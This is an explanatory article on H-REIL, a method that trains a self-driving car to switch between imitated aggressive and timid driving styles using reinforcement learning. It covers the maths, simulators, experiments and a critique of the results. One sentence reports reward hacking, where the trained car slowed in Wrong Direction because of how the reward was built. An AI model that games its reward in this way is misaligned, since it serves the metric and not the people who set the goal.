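# H-REIL: combining imitation and reinforcement learning for near-accident driving

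## Why is driving near an accident hard to learn?

H-REIL (Hierarchical Reinforcement and Imitation Learning) is a method for training a self-driving car to handle traffic in which a collision is likely. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* presented the method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2020. The paper is by Zhangjie Cao and Erdem Bıyık (equal first authors), Woodrow Wang, Allan Raventos, Adrien Gaidon, Guy Rosman and Dorsa Sadigh, of Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute. The car learns an aggressive and a timid driving style from demonstrations, then learns by trial and error in simulation when to use each.

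### A left turn behind a truck

The main example in the H-REIL paper is an unprotected left turn, where a car crosses oncoming traffic that isn't stopped by a red light. A red car turns left while a truck blocks its view of a blue car in the oncoming lane, and the two cars collide. The red car, which the learned system drives, is called the "ego car". The blue car is called the "ado car", and in the experiments its programming makes a collision more likely.

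Cao and colleagues call this a near-accident scenario, meaning that the risk of a crash is high and a small change in the ego car's actions can change the outcome. Their other examples include passing on a narrow road, yielding at a roundabout and merging onto a highway in a short time.

These scenarios are hard for a learning system because of what the H-REIL paper calls a phase transition, a point where a small change in the situation requires a very different action. As an invented example, suppose the ego car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the blue car is 50 metres away. At 12 metres per second, the blue car arrives after about 4.2 seconds, and the ego car just completes the turn. At 13 metres per second, it arrives after about 3.8 seconds, and the cars crash. An increase of one metre per second changes the right action from going to stopping. A sensible driver would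 add a safety margin, but that only moves the threshold to a different speed.

The truck adds a second difficulty because, while it blocks the view, an empty lane and an occupied one look the same from the ego car. No rule based on the current view can tell them apart, however sharp it is. The best such a rule can do is make the car proceed carefully until the view opens up.

### Copying drivers, or learning from crashes

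A policy is a rule that maps what the car observes to throttle, brake and steering commands. In H-REIL the rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. H-REIL combines two approaches to training, imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded driving. The data are pairs of an observation *oᵢ* and the action *aᵢ* that an expert took. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes training as finding the function *F* that minimises the sum of ℓ(*F*(*oᵢ*), *aᵢ*), where the loss ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. Nobody has to define good driving, but nothing in the data marks a crash as worse than a clumsy lane change.

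Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert. The car acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that bring a higher total. A designer might subtract a little for every second of travel and a lot for a collision. The car has to crash many times before it learns from the penalty, so this training happens in simulators.

Cao and colleagues argue that neither imitation nor reinforcement learning is enough alone, largely because there are too many states to cover. Near a phase transition, the right action in one state may be wrong in a neighbouring state, so training has to deal with the critical states one by one. Imitation learning would need demonstrations of all of them, and reinforcement learning would need to explore them all. Cao and colleagues call both requirements "prohibitive". Even two cars on a flat map take eight numbers to describe (two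 for position and two for velocity, per car), and with only ten values for each number there are 100 million combinations. Ten values would also be far too coarse to separate 12 metres per second from 13.

The part of this argument about imitation has held up well. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco and sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Pure imitation did markedly worse in riskier scenes. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward, based on distance to other vehicles and to the road edge, cut failures on the hardest scenes by over 38%. One reason imitation struggles is that good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so their logs contain few examples of getting out of them. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026),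 a car starts close to the road edge. The policy trained by imitation drifts off the road, while one trained by reinforcement learning slows down and steers back.

More data does help, but a lot of it is needed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how often a strong imitation method caused collisions among replayed human traffic. The rate was 25% with 10 minutes of demonstrations, 3.3% with 30 hours, and 1.6% with 52 days.

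The claim about reinforcement learning has held up much less well. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without human driving data in Gigaflow, a simulator where the same network controls every road user. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. At their figure of less than $5 per million kilometres, the computing cost under $8,000. The policy learned to make unprotected left turns, among other skills. Exploration on this scale is therefore affordable now, at least when the simulator supplies the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the network does not have to work from camera images.

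Learning to drive by reinforcement learning alone is still not easy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with open software that did not reach its performance. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), 100 billion steps of training did not close the performance gap between driving among copies of the policy and driving among cars that follow a standard rule-based model. A policy trained only among copies of itself can also learn habits that do not suit human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues found an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% for pure reinforcement learning with a bare-bones reward, and 0.7% when they pulled the policy towards just 30 minutes of human driving. That result supports the broader idea behind H-REIL, that imitation and reinforcement learning work better together, although the method is quite different. Cao and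 colleagues did not test pure reinforcement learning on H-REIL's own scenarios, so it is unknown whether it would have failed there.

### When the demonstrations disagree

Besides limited coverage, imitation learning has the problem that demonstrations from drivers with different styles can contradict each other, which even unlimited data will not fix.

Here is an illustration (it is not from the H-REIL paper). Put throttle and brake on one scale, with positive numbers for throttle and negative ones for braking. Two drivers face the same gap in traffic. One applies +0.8 and goes, the other applies −0.6 and stops. Either could be fine. Now train a network on both, using the absolute error, which is also the loss in H-REIL's imitation stage. If the network outputs *a*, its total error is

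|*a* − 0.8| + |*a* + 0.6|

The total error is 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 at *a* = 0.8, 1.4 + 0 = 1.4 at *a* = −0.6, and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 at *a* = 0.1. It is the same for every action between the two demonstrations, so the loss doesn't rule out +0.1, which makes the car creep into the path of an oncoming car. Neither driver did that, and it may well be worse than what either of them did.

Squared error, the other common choice, is worse in this case. Each driver's own action gives an error of 1.96, while the creep gives 0.98, so training favours the creep. Absolute error works better when the drivers are unevenly split. With two who go and one who stops, its minimum is at +0.8. But that result depends on which action is more common in the data, regardless of how dangerous the gap is.

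Later work confirms the mechanism. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained with squared error learns the mean of the conflicting actions, which usually matches none of them. In *Diffusion-2BC*, a study of simulated driving, Machado and Antonelo (2026) add that in practice a network may instead learn only one of the demonstrated behaviours and drop the other.

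It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared plain regression with models that can represent several alternative actions, and found little difference on most of 28 robot-learning benchmarks. They attribute this to high-dimensional observations and scarce demonstrations, which make it rare for two conflicting actions to appear in nearly the same state. Datres and colleagues also found little real conflict in standard simulation benchmarks.

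H-REIL's data are different because they include both driving styles in the same scenarios by design. The simpler simulator's data contain 80,000 episodes of each style, and each observation is just a few positions and speeds. If conflicting demonstrations cause trouble anywhere, they should do so there.

Cao and colleagues found the clearest evidence of what happened in their other simulator, which uses camera images. They trained a plain imitator on the mixture and ran it 500 times through an intersection where a building hides the ado car. The runs fell into two clusters. Runs in the faster cluster took 20 to 22 seconds and reached the destination less often, while runs in the slower one took 25 to 28 seconds and were safer. They interpret this as the imitator having learned a mildly aggressive policy and a mildly timid one, but not when each is appropriate. This differs slightly from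 the half-hearted action in the example above. A possible reason, which they do not discuss, is that the observation includes the car's own speed. If the car is already moving fast, most of the demonstrations in that state would be aggressive, so the imitator would keep driving aggressively.

### How sharply can a network switch?

The paper's remaining argument is that phase transitions make it hard for reinforcement and imitation learning to capture the right policy, because both methods learn a policy that is smooth across states. This claim, from the introduction, is more careful than and preferable to the abstract's statement that the two methods "cannot model rapid phase transitions".

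The strong version has some merit. An ordinary network computes a continuous function, so its output must pass through every value in between to get from "go" to "stop". *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) showed this by fitting networks to simple functions with a jump. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) even calls conventional policies "incapable of switching decisively between different behaviors".

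But a continuous function can be as steep as you like. In the left-turn example, the whole change from throttle to brake could happen between 12.4 and 12.5 metres per second. If the car's measurement of the other car's speed is off by more than that 0.1 metres per second, such a steep change hardly differs from a true jump in practice. Networks can also learn steep functions in training. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, note that networks can fit even random input-output pairs with 100% accuracy, though they learn smooth patterns before abrupt ones.

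Florence and colleagues also tested a task in which a simulated particle had to head for one goal and, once close to it, switch to a second. With 2,000 demonstrations, ordinary regression networks succeeded 95% of the time in spaces of up to eight dimensions. A method that scores candidate actions and picks the best did as well in up to sixteen. The ordinary networks did learn to switch, but 2,000 demonstrations were enough for them only in lower-dimensional spaces. Pan and colleagues found that when demonstrations are sparse, regression policies learn to switch quickly between behaviours as the observation changes, and are no worse at it than more elaborate models.

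H-REIL is a counterexample to the abstract's wording, because a neural network trained by reinforcement learning handles its phase transitions. The network can switch abruptly because its output is a choice between two driving styles, with nothing in between. A narrower version of the argument still holds. A network needs a lot of data close to the threshold to put a steep change in the right place, and such data are scarce when the threshold is a crash.

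### Two ideas to build on

Codevilla and colleagues developed conditional imitation learning to handle one kind of contradictory demonstration. At a junction, the same camera image can precede a left or right turn, depending on where the driver is going. Their method records the driver's intention as a command and gives the network a separate branch for each command. The branches share the layers that process the image, and the command selects which branch to use. They tested this in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck. If the commands are "aggressive" and "timid" instead of "left" and "right", the same design keeps +0.8 and −0.6 in separate branches, so the network no longer averages them.

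It cannot operate the switch itself, so a passenger or a route planner has to supply the command while the car is driving. That works for directions, but a route planner does not measure how risky a particular gap is.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning offers a way to learn such choices. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built a chain of managers and workers to search a maze. Each manager orders the level below to move to another region or search the current one, and rewards it for obeying, even if the order was a mistake. On a 32-by-32 maze, the system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first but then overtook it, because a manager can explore in large steps.

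The gap is at the lower level, where the workers also learn from rewards. In a maze, it is easy to check whether a worker reached the right region. Cao and colleagues argue that it is much harder to write a reward that reproduces how an aggressive human drives. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues have since produced a range of driving styles, from cautious to reckless, by randomising the weights in the reward, but those styles are not copied from any human driver.

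H-REIL's upper level also does less than a feudal manager. It sets no goals and only chooses which of the already trained driving policies has control. This is closer to earlier work by Satinder Singh, which Dayan and Hinton mention as the converse of their own. Another hybrid that Cao and colleagues cite, by Le and co-authors in 2018, used imitation learning for the upper level and reinforcement learning for the lower one. H-REIL reverses this because people can demonstrate aggressive or timid driving but cannot easily demonstrate when to switch between them.

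## How does H-REIL learn to drive and to switch modes?

H-REIL's two training stages, imitation and then reinforcement learning, use the same mathematical description of traffic.

### Traffic as a decision problem

Cao and colleagues model traffic as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for problems where an agent makes a series of decisions with incomplete information. For the left turn behind a truck, it has these parts:

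- The state *s* is the position and velocity of every vehicle at one time step.
- The observation *o* is what the ego car receives. While the truck hides the blue car, the blue car's position and speed are missing from it. *O*(*o* | *s*) is the probability of each observation in a given state.
- The action *a* is the throttle or brake, plus the steering.
- The transition function *f* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. It deals in probabilities because of noise and because the blue car may do different things.
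- The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that the ego car receives at every step.

An episode ends when the ego car crashes, arrives or runs out of time.

Memory is often useful in problems like this, because if the blue car was visible a second ago, it is probably still there when the truck hides it. H-REIL's policies take only the current observation as input, so they have no record of the blue car once it is hidden.

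### Learning the two styles

For each of *n* driving styles (two in the experiments), the imitation stage has *K* recorded pairs of an observation and an action. Training minimises the average error

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*K*) Σₜ |*aᵢᵗ* − *πᵢ*(*oᵢᵗ*)|  (equation 1)

Here *i* is the style, *t* is the recorded pair, and *πᵢ* is the low-level policy for that style. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences in throttle and steering. If the driver applied 0.8 throttle and 0.1 steering and the network outputs 0.6 and 0, the error is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

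The low-level policies are branches of a single network, as in conditional imitation learning. Codevilla and colleagues also tried a simpler design that fed the command into the network as an extra input, but nothing forced the network to use it. H-REIL minimizes absolute errors instead of the squared errors that Codevilla and colleagues used, but the choice matters less when each branch copies only one driving style.

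Imitation suits this level because a driver who sticks to one style does much the same thing in similar situations, so a branch can generalise from a few demonstrations. But the right action still changes abruptly at some points, because even a timid driver has to decide whether a gap is big enough.

Switching can also put a branch in situations that its training data may hardly cover. Timid demonstrations mostly show a car that has been driving gently from the start, but if the timid branch takes over halfway through an aggressive approach, it has to control a fast car close to a junction. Codevilla and colleagues dealt with a related problem by disturbing the controls while an expert drove, then training on the expert's corrections. H-REIL's second stage can partly make up for this because it learns by trial and error with the branches as they are. If late handovers end in crashes, it can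 learn to hand over earlier.

### Learning when to switch

After the imitation stage, the branches stay fixed while the high-level policy, Π, is trained. Π picks a branch, which drives for *t_s* simulator steps (the switching interval) before Π picks again.

This amounts to a second decision process with the same states and observations, but with only *n* possible actions. Action 2, for instance, puts *π*₂ in control for the next *t_s* steps. The reward for a decision, *R_h*, is the sum of the ordinary rewards over those steps. Training looks for the Π that maximises

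E[ Σⱼ Σₒ *O*(*o* | *sⱼ*) *R_h*(*sⱼ*, Π(*o*)) ]  (equation 2)

where *j* counts the decisions, and each new state *sⱼ*₊₁ results from letting the chosen branch drive from *sⱼ*. In words, the best Π has the highest total reward on average, over everything the car might observe and every way the traffic might develop.

Cao and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, though any reinforcement learning algorithm could attempt it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO to improve a policy in limited steps (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). It alternates between collecting runs with the current policy and using those runs to adjust the policy. Π gives each mode a probability, and the simulator samples from these, so the car tries both modes. For each decision, PPO estimates an advantage *A*, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that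 situation. It then makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

A big change based on one batch of runs can ruin a policy. If *r* is the new probability of a decision divided by the old one, PPO therefore maximises the average of

min( *r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A* )

where "clip" keeps *r* within the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose Π chose the timid mode with probability 0.5 and the result was better than expected. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further on the same data brings no extra gain. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, largely because of a disastrous result on one task.

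Choosing between modes makes abrupt changes of behaviour easy. Π's probabilities vary smoothly with inputs such as the blue car's speed. Suppose H-REIL follows whichever mode is more likely, and the aggressive mode gets 51% at 12.4 metres per second and 49% at 12.5. The command can then jump from +0.8 to −0.6, although the probabilities have barely changed.

Π is still limited to what the branches can do. If both accelerate in some situation, no choice of mode will make the car brake.

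Reinforcement learning suits the upper level because a reward can express the trade-off between speed and safety, and because trying two modes is much easier than trying every combination of throttle and steering. The reward can also be simple. For example, Cao and colleagues don't penalize jerky driving, because the demonstrations are already smooth. This only works if *t_s* is large enough, since a car that switched modes at every step could be very jerky.

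### How long to hold a mode

A longer switching interval makes learning easier. In a run of 200 simulator steps, *t_s* = 1 gives 200 decisions and 2²⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁶⁰) possible sequences of two modes, while *t_s* = 10 gives 20 decisions and about a million sequences. A collision penalty occurs at most once per run, so it is easier to learn which decision caused it when there are 20 decisions instead of 200.

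Some other reinforcement learning methods similarly use action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once. According to *SEAR* (2026), this spreads reward information faster and more stably, especially in long tasks with rare rewards, but the policy can react less often. H-REIL loses less responsiveness because it commits only to a driving style, and the chosen branch still computes new controls at every step. Even the aggressive branch can brake mid-interval. A mode held for *t_s* steps is an "option" in the terminology of *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), meaning a policy that runs for a period of time and keeps responding to the situation as it does.

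Because H-REIL chooses a mode only once every *t_s* steps, it can be late to change style. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a *t_s* of 10, it chooses once a second. If the blue car appears just after a decision, an ego car travelling at 15 metres per second covers almost 15 metres before the timid mode can take over. *Select before Act* (2025) similarly argues that methods that decide in advance how many times to repeat an action handle emergencies less well than methods that check at every step whether to continue. This matters more for H-REIL than for most robots because near-accident driving consists largely of emergencies.

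One possible remedy is to let the high-level policy interrupt a mode. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a rule that drops the current option whenever switching has a higher expected return. If the options are fixed, this rule is at least as good as letting each option finish. H-REIL's modes are fixed after the imitation stage, so one could train with a long interval and allow interruptions after training.

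But that result assumes that the agent observes the full state and has accurate estimates of the returns. When a car is hidden, a longer interval might even help. If Π picks the timid mode while the blue car is visible, that mode stays in control for a few steps after the truck blocks the view, which gives the ego car a crude memory.

### What the reward favours

The reward has two terms. The efficiency term is negative at every step, which encourages the car to reach its destination quickly. Without it, staying parked would earn the maximum reward. The safety term is zero unless the car collides, when it becomes a very large negative number. It has to be large partly because a crash ends the episode. If the collision penalty were smaller than the efficiency penalties for the rest of the trip, crashing would earn more reward than finishing the drive.

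Whether switching is worth learning depends on the balance between the two terms. In an invented example, half the runs are easy, with no possible collision, and half are difficult. Aggressive driving incurs a travel-time penalty of 10 in every run and leads to a collision in half of the difficult ones. Timid driving never leads to a collision, but its travel-time penalty is 20 in easy runs and 25 in difficult ones. For simplicity, a crash does not change the travel-time penalty.

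With a collision penalty of 100, an aggressive car loses 10 in an easy run and an average of 10 + 50 = 60 in a difficult one. The table shows expected returns over both kinds of run. "Switching" means driving aggressively in easy runs and timidly in difficult ones.

| Strategy | Collision penalty 100 | Collision penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always aggressive | −35 | −12.5 |
| Always timid | −22.5 | −22.5 |
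| Switching | −17.5 | −17.5 |

Switching is best with the larger penalty. With the smaller one, the best policy is to always drive aggressively and accept the crashes, because even in a difficult run an aggressive car loses only 15 on average, while a timid one loses 25. Switching becomes better than constant aggressive driving when the penalty exceeds 30.

A very high penalty can also remove the benefit of switching, because a real car can't always identify which kind of run it is in. If it mistakes one difficult run in ten for an easy one and drives aggressively, switching returns −19.25 at a penalty of 100, still better than the timid car's −22.5. At this error rate, always driving timidly is better once the penalty exceeds 230.

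Cao and colleagues chose the weights so that the high-level policy could not settle on one mode. That makes sense for an experiment about switching, but it means the weights were not chosen to reflect how bad a crash is compared with a few seconds of delay.

### What the theory guarantees

The paper's theory starts with a car that picks a mode at random at each decision, regardless of the traffic. Proposition 1 gives a condition under which this would be better than sticking to one mode.

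Let *U\** be the expected total reward of the best possible sequence of modes, *U′* that of the worst, and *T* the number of decisions. There are *n*ᵀ sequences, so if every mode is equally likely each time, the best sequence comes up with probability 1/*n*ᵀ. Even if all the other sequences were as bad as the worst one, random switching would on average earn

*U′* + (*U\** − *U′*)/*n*ᵀ

It therefore beats every mode used alone if they all score below this value. Cao and colleagues state the condition with a constant *a*, which must be larger than *U\** − *U′*, and require each mode alone to score below *U\** − *a* + *a*/*n*ᵀ. This threshold rises toward the value above as *a* shrinks toward *U\** − *U′*.

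The proposition applies only when always driving aggressively and always driving timidly both score almost as low as the worst possible sequence of modes. The paper does not calculate this, but it follows from the proposition's condition. With two modes and ten decisions, there are 1,024 sequences. If the worst sequence scores 0 and the best scores 100, each of the two styles must score below 100/1,024, or about 0.1. With 20 decisions, the limit is about 0.0001.

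Random switching can do better than this bound, which assumes the worst about every other sequence. Cao and colleagues also note that uneven probabilities give a better bound if the best sequence is known to favour one mode. If eight of its ten decisions are timid, choosing timid 80% of the time raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.7, which is still tiny. They acknowledge that the proposition's assumptions may not hold for driving in general.

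Remark 1 shows that switching between the drivers at random can do worse than following either one, even when the true reward lies halfway between theirs. Suppose the true reward weights efficiency and safety equally, while the aggressive driver weights them 1.8 to 0.2 and the timid driver 0.2 to 1.8. Cao and colleagues construct an example with four states and two actions. The aggressive driver always takes the first action, the timid driver always takes the second, and both earn a total of 0. Mixing them at random, with the same probabilities in every state, does worse because it risks a reward of −2 in two of the states. Choosing the right mode in each state earns a total of *T*, or one point per step.

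In driving, a car could enter the junction aggressively, then switch to timid driving in the middle and stop in front of oncoming traffic. Either style might have been fine on its own, but the timing of the switch matters, and switching at random doesn't account for it.

Proposition 2 states that the optimal policy for switching modes, the solution to equation 2, is at least as good as keeping any one mode for the whole episode. This is because equation 2 allows policies that always choose the same mode, so the best allowed policy can't be worse than any of them. The result holds for any set of driving policies, however well they drive.

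In the proposition, "at least as good" refers to expected reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still have more collisions. In the invented example with a collision penalty of 10, the optimal policy is to always drive aggressively, which leads to a crash in a quarter of all runs, while the timid car never crashes. Even with a penalty of 100, the car that misreads one difficult run in ten earns more reward than the timid car, although it crashes in 2.5% of runs.

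The proposition also concerns the optimal policy, which PPO may not find. According to OpenAI's programmer's guide to the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, policies usually become less random during training as they exploit rewards they have already found, and this can trap them in a local optimum. Small changes to the policy then bring no improvement, although a very different policy would be better. In H-REIL's case, early crashes could make the aggressive mode so unlikely that the car seldom tries it again, even on an empty road. The theory doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to show whether a trained switch outperforms its own modes.

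## How was it tested, and what did the tests find?

Cao and colleagues tested H-REIL on five traffic scenarios of their own design, using one very simple simulator and one more realistic one.

### Two simulators

The simple simulator is CARLO, short for "CARLA - Low Budget", which Cao and colleagues wrote. It shows traffic as a flat diagram seen from above. It leaves out perception by giving the policy the ego car's position and velocity as numbers. The policy also receives the ado car's position and velocity, with some random noise, unless something blocks the view. Collecting data in CARLO takes little computing power.

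Its physics is basic too. The H-REIL paper describes a point-mass model, which treats each car as a moving dot. According to Stanford-ILIAD's *CARLO*, which describes the lab's code, the public version now uses a bicycle model, and the point-mass code is still there but inactive. A bicycle model represents the car by one front wheel and one rear wheel, so the car turns along an arc that depends on the steering angle and the distance between the wheels. Stanford's *Problem Set 3* (2024), a robotics assignment that uses a modified CARLO, also describes a bicycle model. Rerunning the experiments with the current code might therefore give different results.

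The public code detects collisions but does not simulate the impact. This matters little for H-REIL because a collision ends the run anyway, but it means a scrape at walking pace counts the same as a head-on crash.

The more realistic simulator is CARLA, which *CARLA* (2017) introduced as an open-source tool for research on urban driving. Here the policy receives the ego car's position and velocity and a picture from a front camera. In four of the five scenarios, Cao and colleagues ran an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on the picture, then replaced the picture with a black image that has a white box wherever the detector found a car. In the fifth, Merge, the ado car usually drives alongside and is only partly in view, so they kept the colour images and added views to the front right and to the right.

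In CARLA, a white box shows roughly where the other car is, but a single image doesn't show how fast it is moving, and H-REIL's policies use only the current observation. A policy can learn to be careful when a car is in a certain place, but not to tell a slow car from a fast one there. The right action in the left-turn example depended on the other car's speed, which CARLO supplies with some noise. The CARLA results are therefore weak evidence about phase transitions that depend on that speed.

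### Five ways to have an accident

Each scenario has one ado car:

- **Cross Traffic:** the ego car crosses an intersection where a building hides the ado car.
- **Halting Car:** the ego car follows the ado car, which occasionally stops abruptly.
- **Wrong Direction:** the ado car approaches from the opposite direction and cuts into the ego car's lane.
- **Unprotected Turn:** the ego car makes the left turn behind a truck.
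- **Merge:** the ego car tries to move in between the ado car and another car ahead of it, but the ado car may accelerate to close the gap.

The simulator makes each run difficult or easy with equal probability. In a difficult run, the ado car behaves as described. In an easy one, it is either absent or unable to hit the ego car. The cars' starting positions also vary a little at random.

The easy runs let the car benefit from driving fast. If every run were difficult, the timid mode might always be the right choice, leaving little to learn about switching. But the ego car can't always distinguish easy runs from difficult ones, so in Cross Traffic, even under the best policy, it has to slow down on some empty roads.

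### Who gave the demonstrations?

In the first four scenarios, the "experts" were an aggressive and a timid driving program that Cao and colleagues wrote by hand, with rules based on the positions and velocities of the cars. Both tried to reach the destination without an accident, but they differed in reaction time, acceleration and willingness to take risks. The programs supplied 80,000 episodes per mode for each scenario in CARLO, and 100 per mode in CARLA.

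Only Merge used human driving. One person drove in CARLA, trying to be either aggressive or timid. Cao and colleagues do not report how many episodes this produced.

This fits poorly with the argument for imitation, which was that it is hard to write a reward that reproduces an aggressive human driver, because four of the scenarios had no human driver to reproduce. Someone who already has an aggressive program and a timid one could let the high-level policy switch between them directly. Imitation is still useful in CARLA, where it can turn rules about exact positions into a policy that works from camera images. In CARLO, the policy gets much the same information as the rules, so it is hard to see what imitating them adds.

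The paper also claims that a network can learn a single consistent style from a few demonstrations. The 100 episodes in CARLA are better support for this claim, which the 80,000 episodes in CARLO don't test.

### Results in CARLA

Cao and colleagues compared H-REIL with four other drivers:

- IL, a single network without branches, which learned from the aggressive and timid demonstrations mixed together.
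- AGGRESSIVE, which learned only from the aggressive demonstrations.
- TIMID, which learned only from the timid ones.
- RANDOM, which switches between the aggressive and timid policies with equal probability at every decision.

They ran each driver 100 times per scenario and measured the average reward, the time to completion and the collision rate, which counts difficult runs only. They published the results as bar charts without a table, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. This is how they describe H-REIL's overall performance in CARLA:

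| Compared with | H-REIL's collision rate | H-REIL's completion time |
|---|---|---|
| IL | lower | shorter |
| AGGRESSIVE | lower | no comparison stated |
| TIMID | comparable | shorter |
| RANDOM | lower | comparable |

H-REIL's average reward was better than or comparable to that of every other driver in all five scenarios. This is less impressive than it sounds because H-REIL is the only one of the five drivers that trained to maximise this reward, and the reward's weights already favour switching. Collisions and completion times are more informative because their meaning doesn't depend on the weights.

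The most convincing comparison is with RANDOM. Both drivers switch between an aggressive and a timid policy and take about as long to arrive, but H-REIL crashes less. This is most likely because it picks better moments to use the timid policy, which is what the high-level policy is supposed to learn.

The small number of runs makes the comparison with TIMID less certain. If half of the 100 runs were difficult, each collision rate rests on about 50 runs. At a true rate of 10%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction. A driver with no crashes in all 50 runs could still have a true collision rate of almost 6%. "Comparable" here means that the test found no clear difference, and it could easily have missed one that would matter on a road. One bar chart label describes H-REIL as "almost as safe" as TIMID, which suggests that TIMID was slightly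 ahead.

Cao and colleagues blame IL's failures in several scenarios on inadequate demonstrations. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because IL learned from both sets of demonstrations, twice as many as TIMID had, and still collided more. Part of TIMID's advantage is that it drives slowly, but the result is also consistent with contradictory demonstrations having hurt IL.

### More data, fewer crashes for the imitator

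The CARLO results support the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues plotted the ego car's speed against its position in Halting Car and Wrong Direction, the two scenarios where the car doesn't change direction. TIMID was always fairly slow. AGGRESSIVE was fast and crashed more often, and in Halting Car it was sometimes going too fast for braking to help. IL and H-REIL both drove at medium speeds and had a comparable number of accidents, but H-REIL was faster.

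With 800 times as many demonstrations as in CARLA, and positions and speeds instead of images, IL was about as safe as H-REIL in these two scenarios. H-REIL's remaining advantage was speed. The experiments can't separate the effects of more data and simpler observations, because both changed at once.

The plots also show that collisions were most likely between positions 35 and 75 on the road in Halting Car, and between 25 and 45 in Wrong Direction. H-REIL tended to choose the timid mode in these stretches and the aggressive mode elsewhere, which is where it gained time. IL mixed the two styles with no such clear division.

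Maps of the car's path in CARLO show similar behaviour in other scenarios. H-REIL switched to the timid mode near the intersection in Cross Traffic and Unprotected Turn, and close to the ado car in Halting Car. In Wrong Direction, however, the car also slowed down before the ado car swerved off the road, which Cao and colleagues call reward hacking.

### Arriving on time

Cao and colleagues also used the 500-run CARLA test, in which IL's runs fell into two clusters, to measure speed and safety together without using the reward. In Cross Traffic, they counted how often the ego car reached its destination safely within a time limit, for limits between roughly 15 and 30 seconds. Crashes and late arrivals both counted as failures.

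With short time limits, AGGRESSIVE had the highest completion rate. Longer limits didn't help it much, because most of its failures were collisions rather than timeouts. H-REIL's completion rate was higher than or comparable to those of IL and RANDOM throughout, and Cao and colleagues conclude that it offers the best trade-off overall.

This is stronger evidence than the 100-run comparisons because, with 500 runs, chance moves a completion rate by only about 4 percentage points either way. The test also shows that the best driver depends on how much a late arrival matters. AGGRESSIVE might be the right choice for the few passengers who regard arriving after 20 seconds as no better than crashing. However, the test covers only one scenario, in which slowing down at a particular place is most of the solution.

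### What viewers preferred

Cao and colleagues also asked 49 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), to rate the driving from 1 (least preferred) to 7 (most preferred). For these ratings, they generated 18 Merge trajectories each for AGGRESSIVE, TIMID, IL and H-REIL. H-REIL had the highest average rating, and it differed from each of the other three by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.005, two-sample t-test).

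The p-value may be too small. A two-sample t-test assumes that all ratings are independent, but some people rate everything highly, and nearly everyone will give a low rating to a trajectory with an obvious crash. If all 49 people rated all 72 trajectories, there would be 3,528 ratings, but the amount of independent evidence would be closer to the number of people and trajectories. Cao and colleagues don't report how many trajectories each person rated or whether they adjusted for the lack of independence.

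The study also left out RANDOM. In the CARLA tests, RANDOM took about as long as H-REIL, so including it would have shown whether viewers liked H-REIL's timing or just preferred driving that was neither very fast nor very slow. Viewers' ratings measure how the driving looks. They can reflect hesitation or rudeness that a collision rate doesn't capture, but 18 trajectories are too few to reveal a rare crash.

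### Missing opponents

None of the four baselines learned by reinforcement learning alone, although three years earlier *CARLA* had compared such a driver, in the same simulator, with one trained by imitation and with a conventional modular system. The approach has since become common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 peer-reviewed papers that train, test or validate reinforcement learning policies in CARLA. It lists rare rewards among the persistent difficulties, which supports part of Cao and colleagues' case against pure reinforcement learning. But H-REIL's scenarios are short and have only two or three cars, so pure reinforcement learning might have handled them without demonstrations.

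The tests also don't compare H-REIL with a hand-written switching rule, such as one that drives aggressively by default and switches to timid within 30 metres of a blind intersection or another car. Such a rule takes a few lines of code, and H-REIL's behaviour in the CARLO maps looks a lot like it. Cao and colleagues object that driving rules are tedious to write and fail in unexpected cases, which is a good objection for driving in general. But the tests used five known scenarios, and the team had already written complete rule-based drivers for four of them. These tests would offer little reason to train a high-level policy if the simple rule did as well as H-REIL, but a clearly worse result for the rule would be good evidence that H-REIL had learned something subtler than where to slow down.

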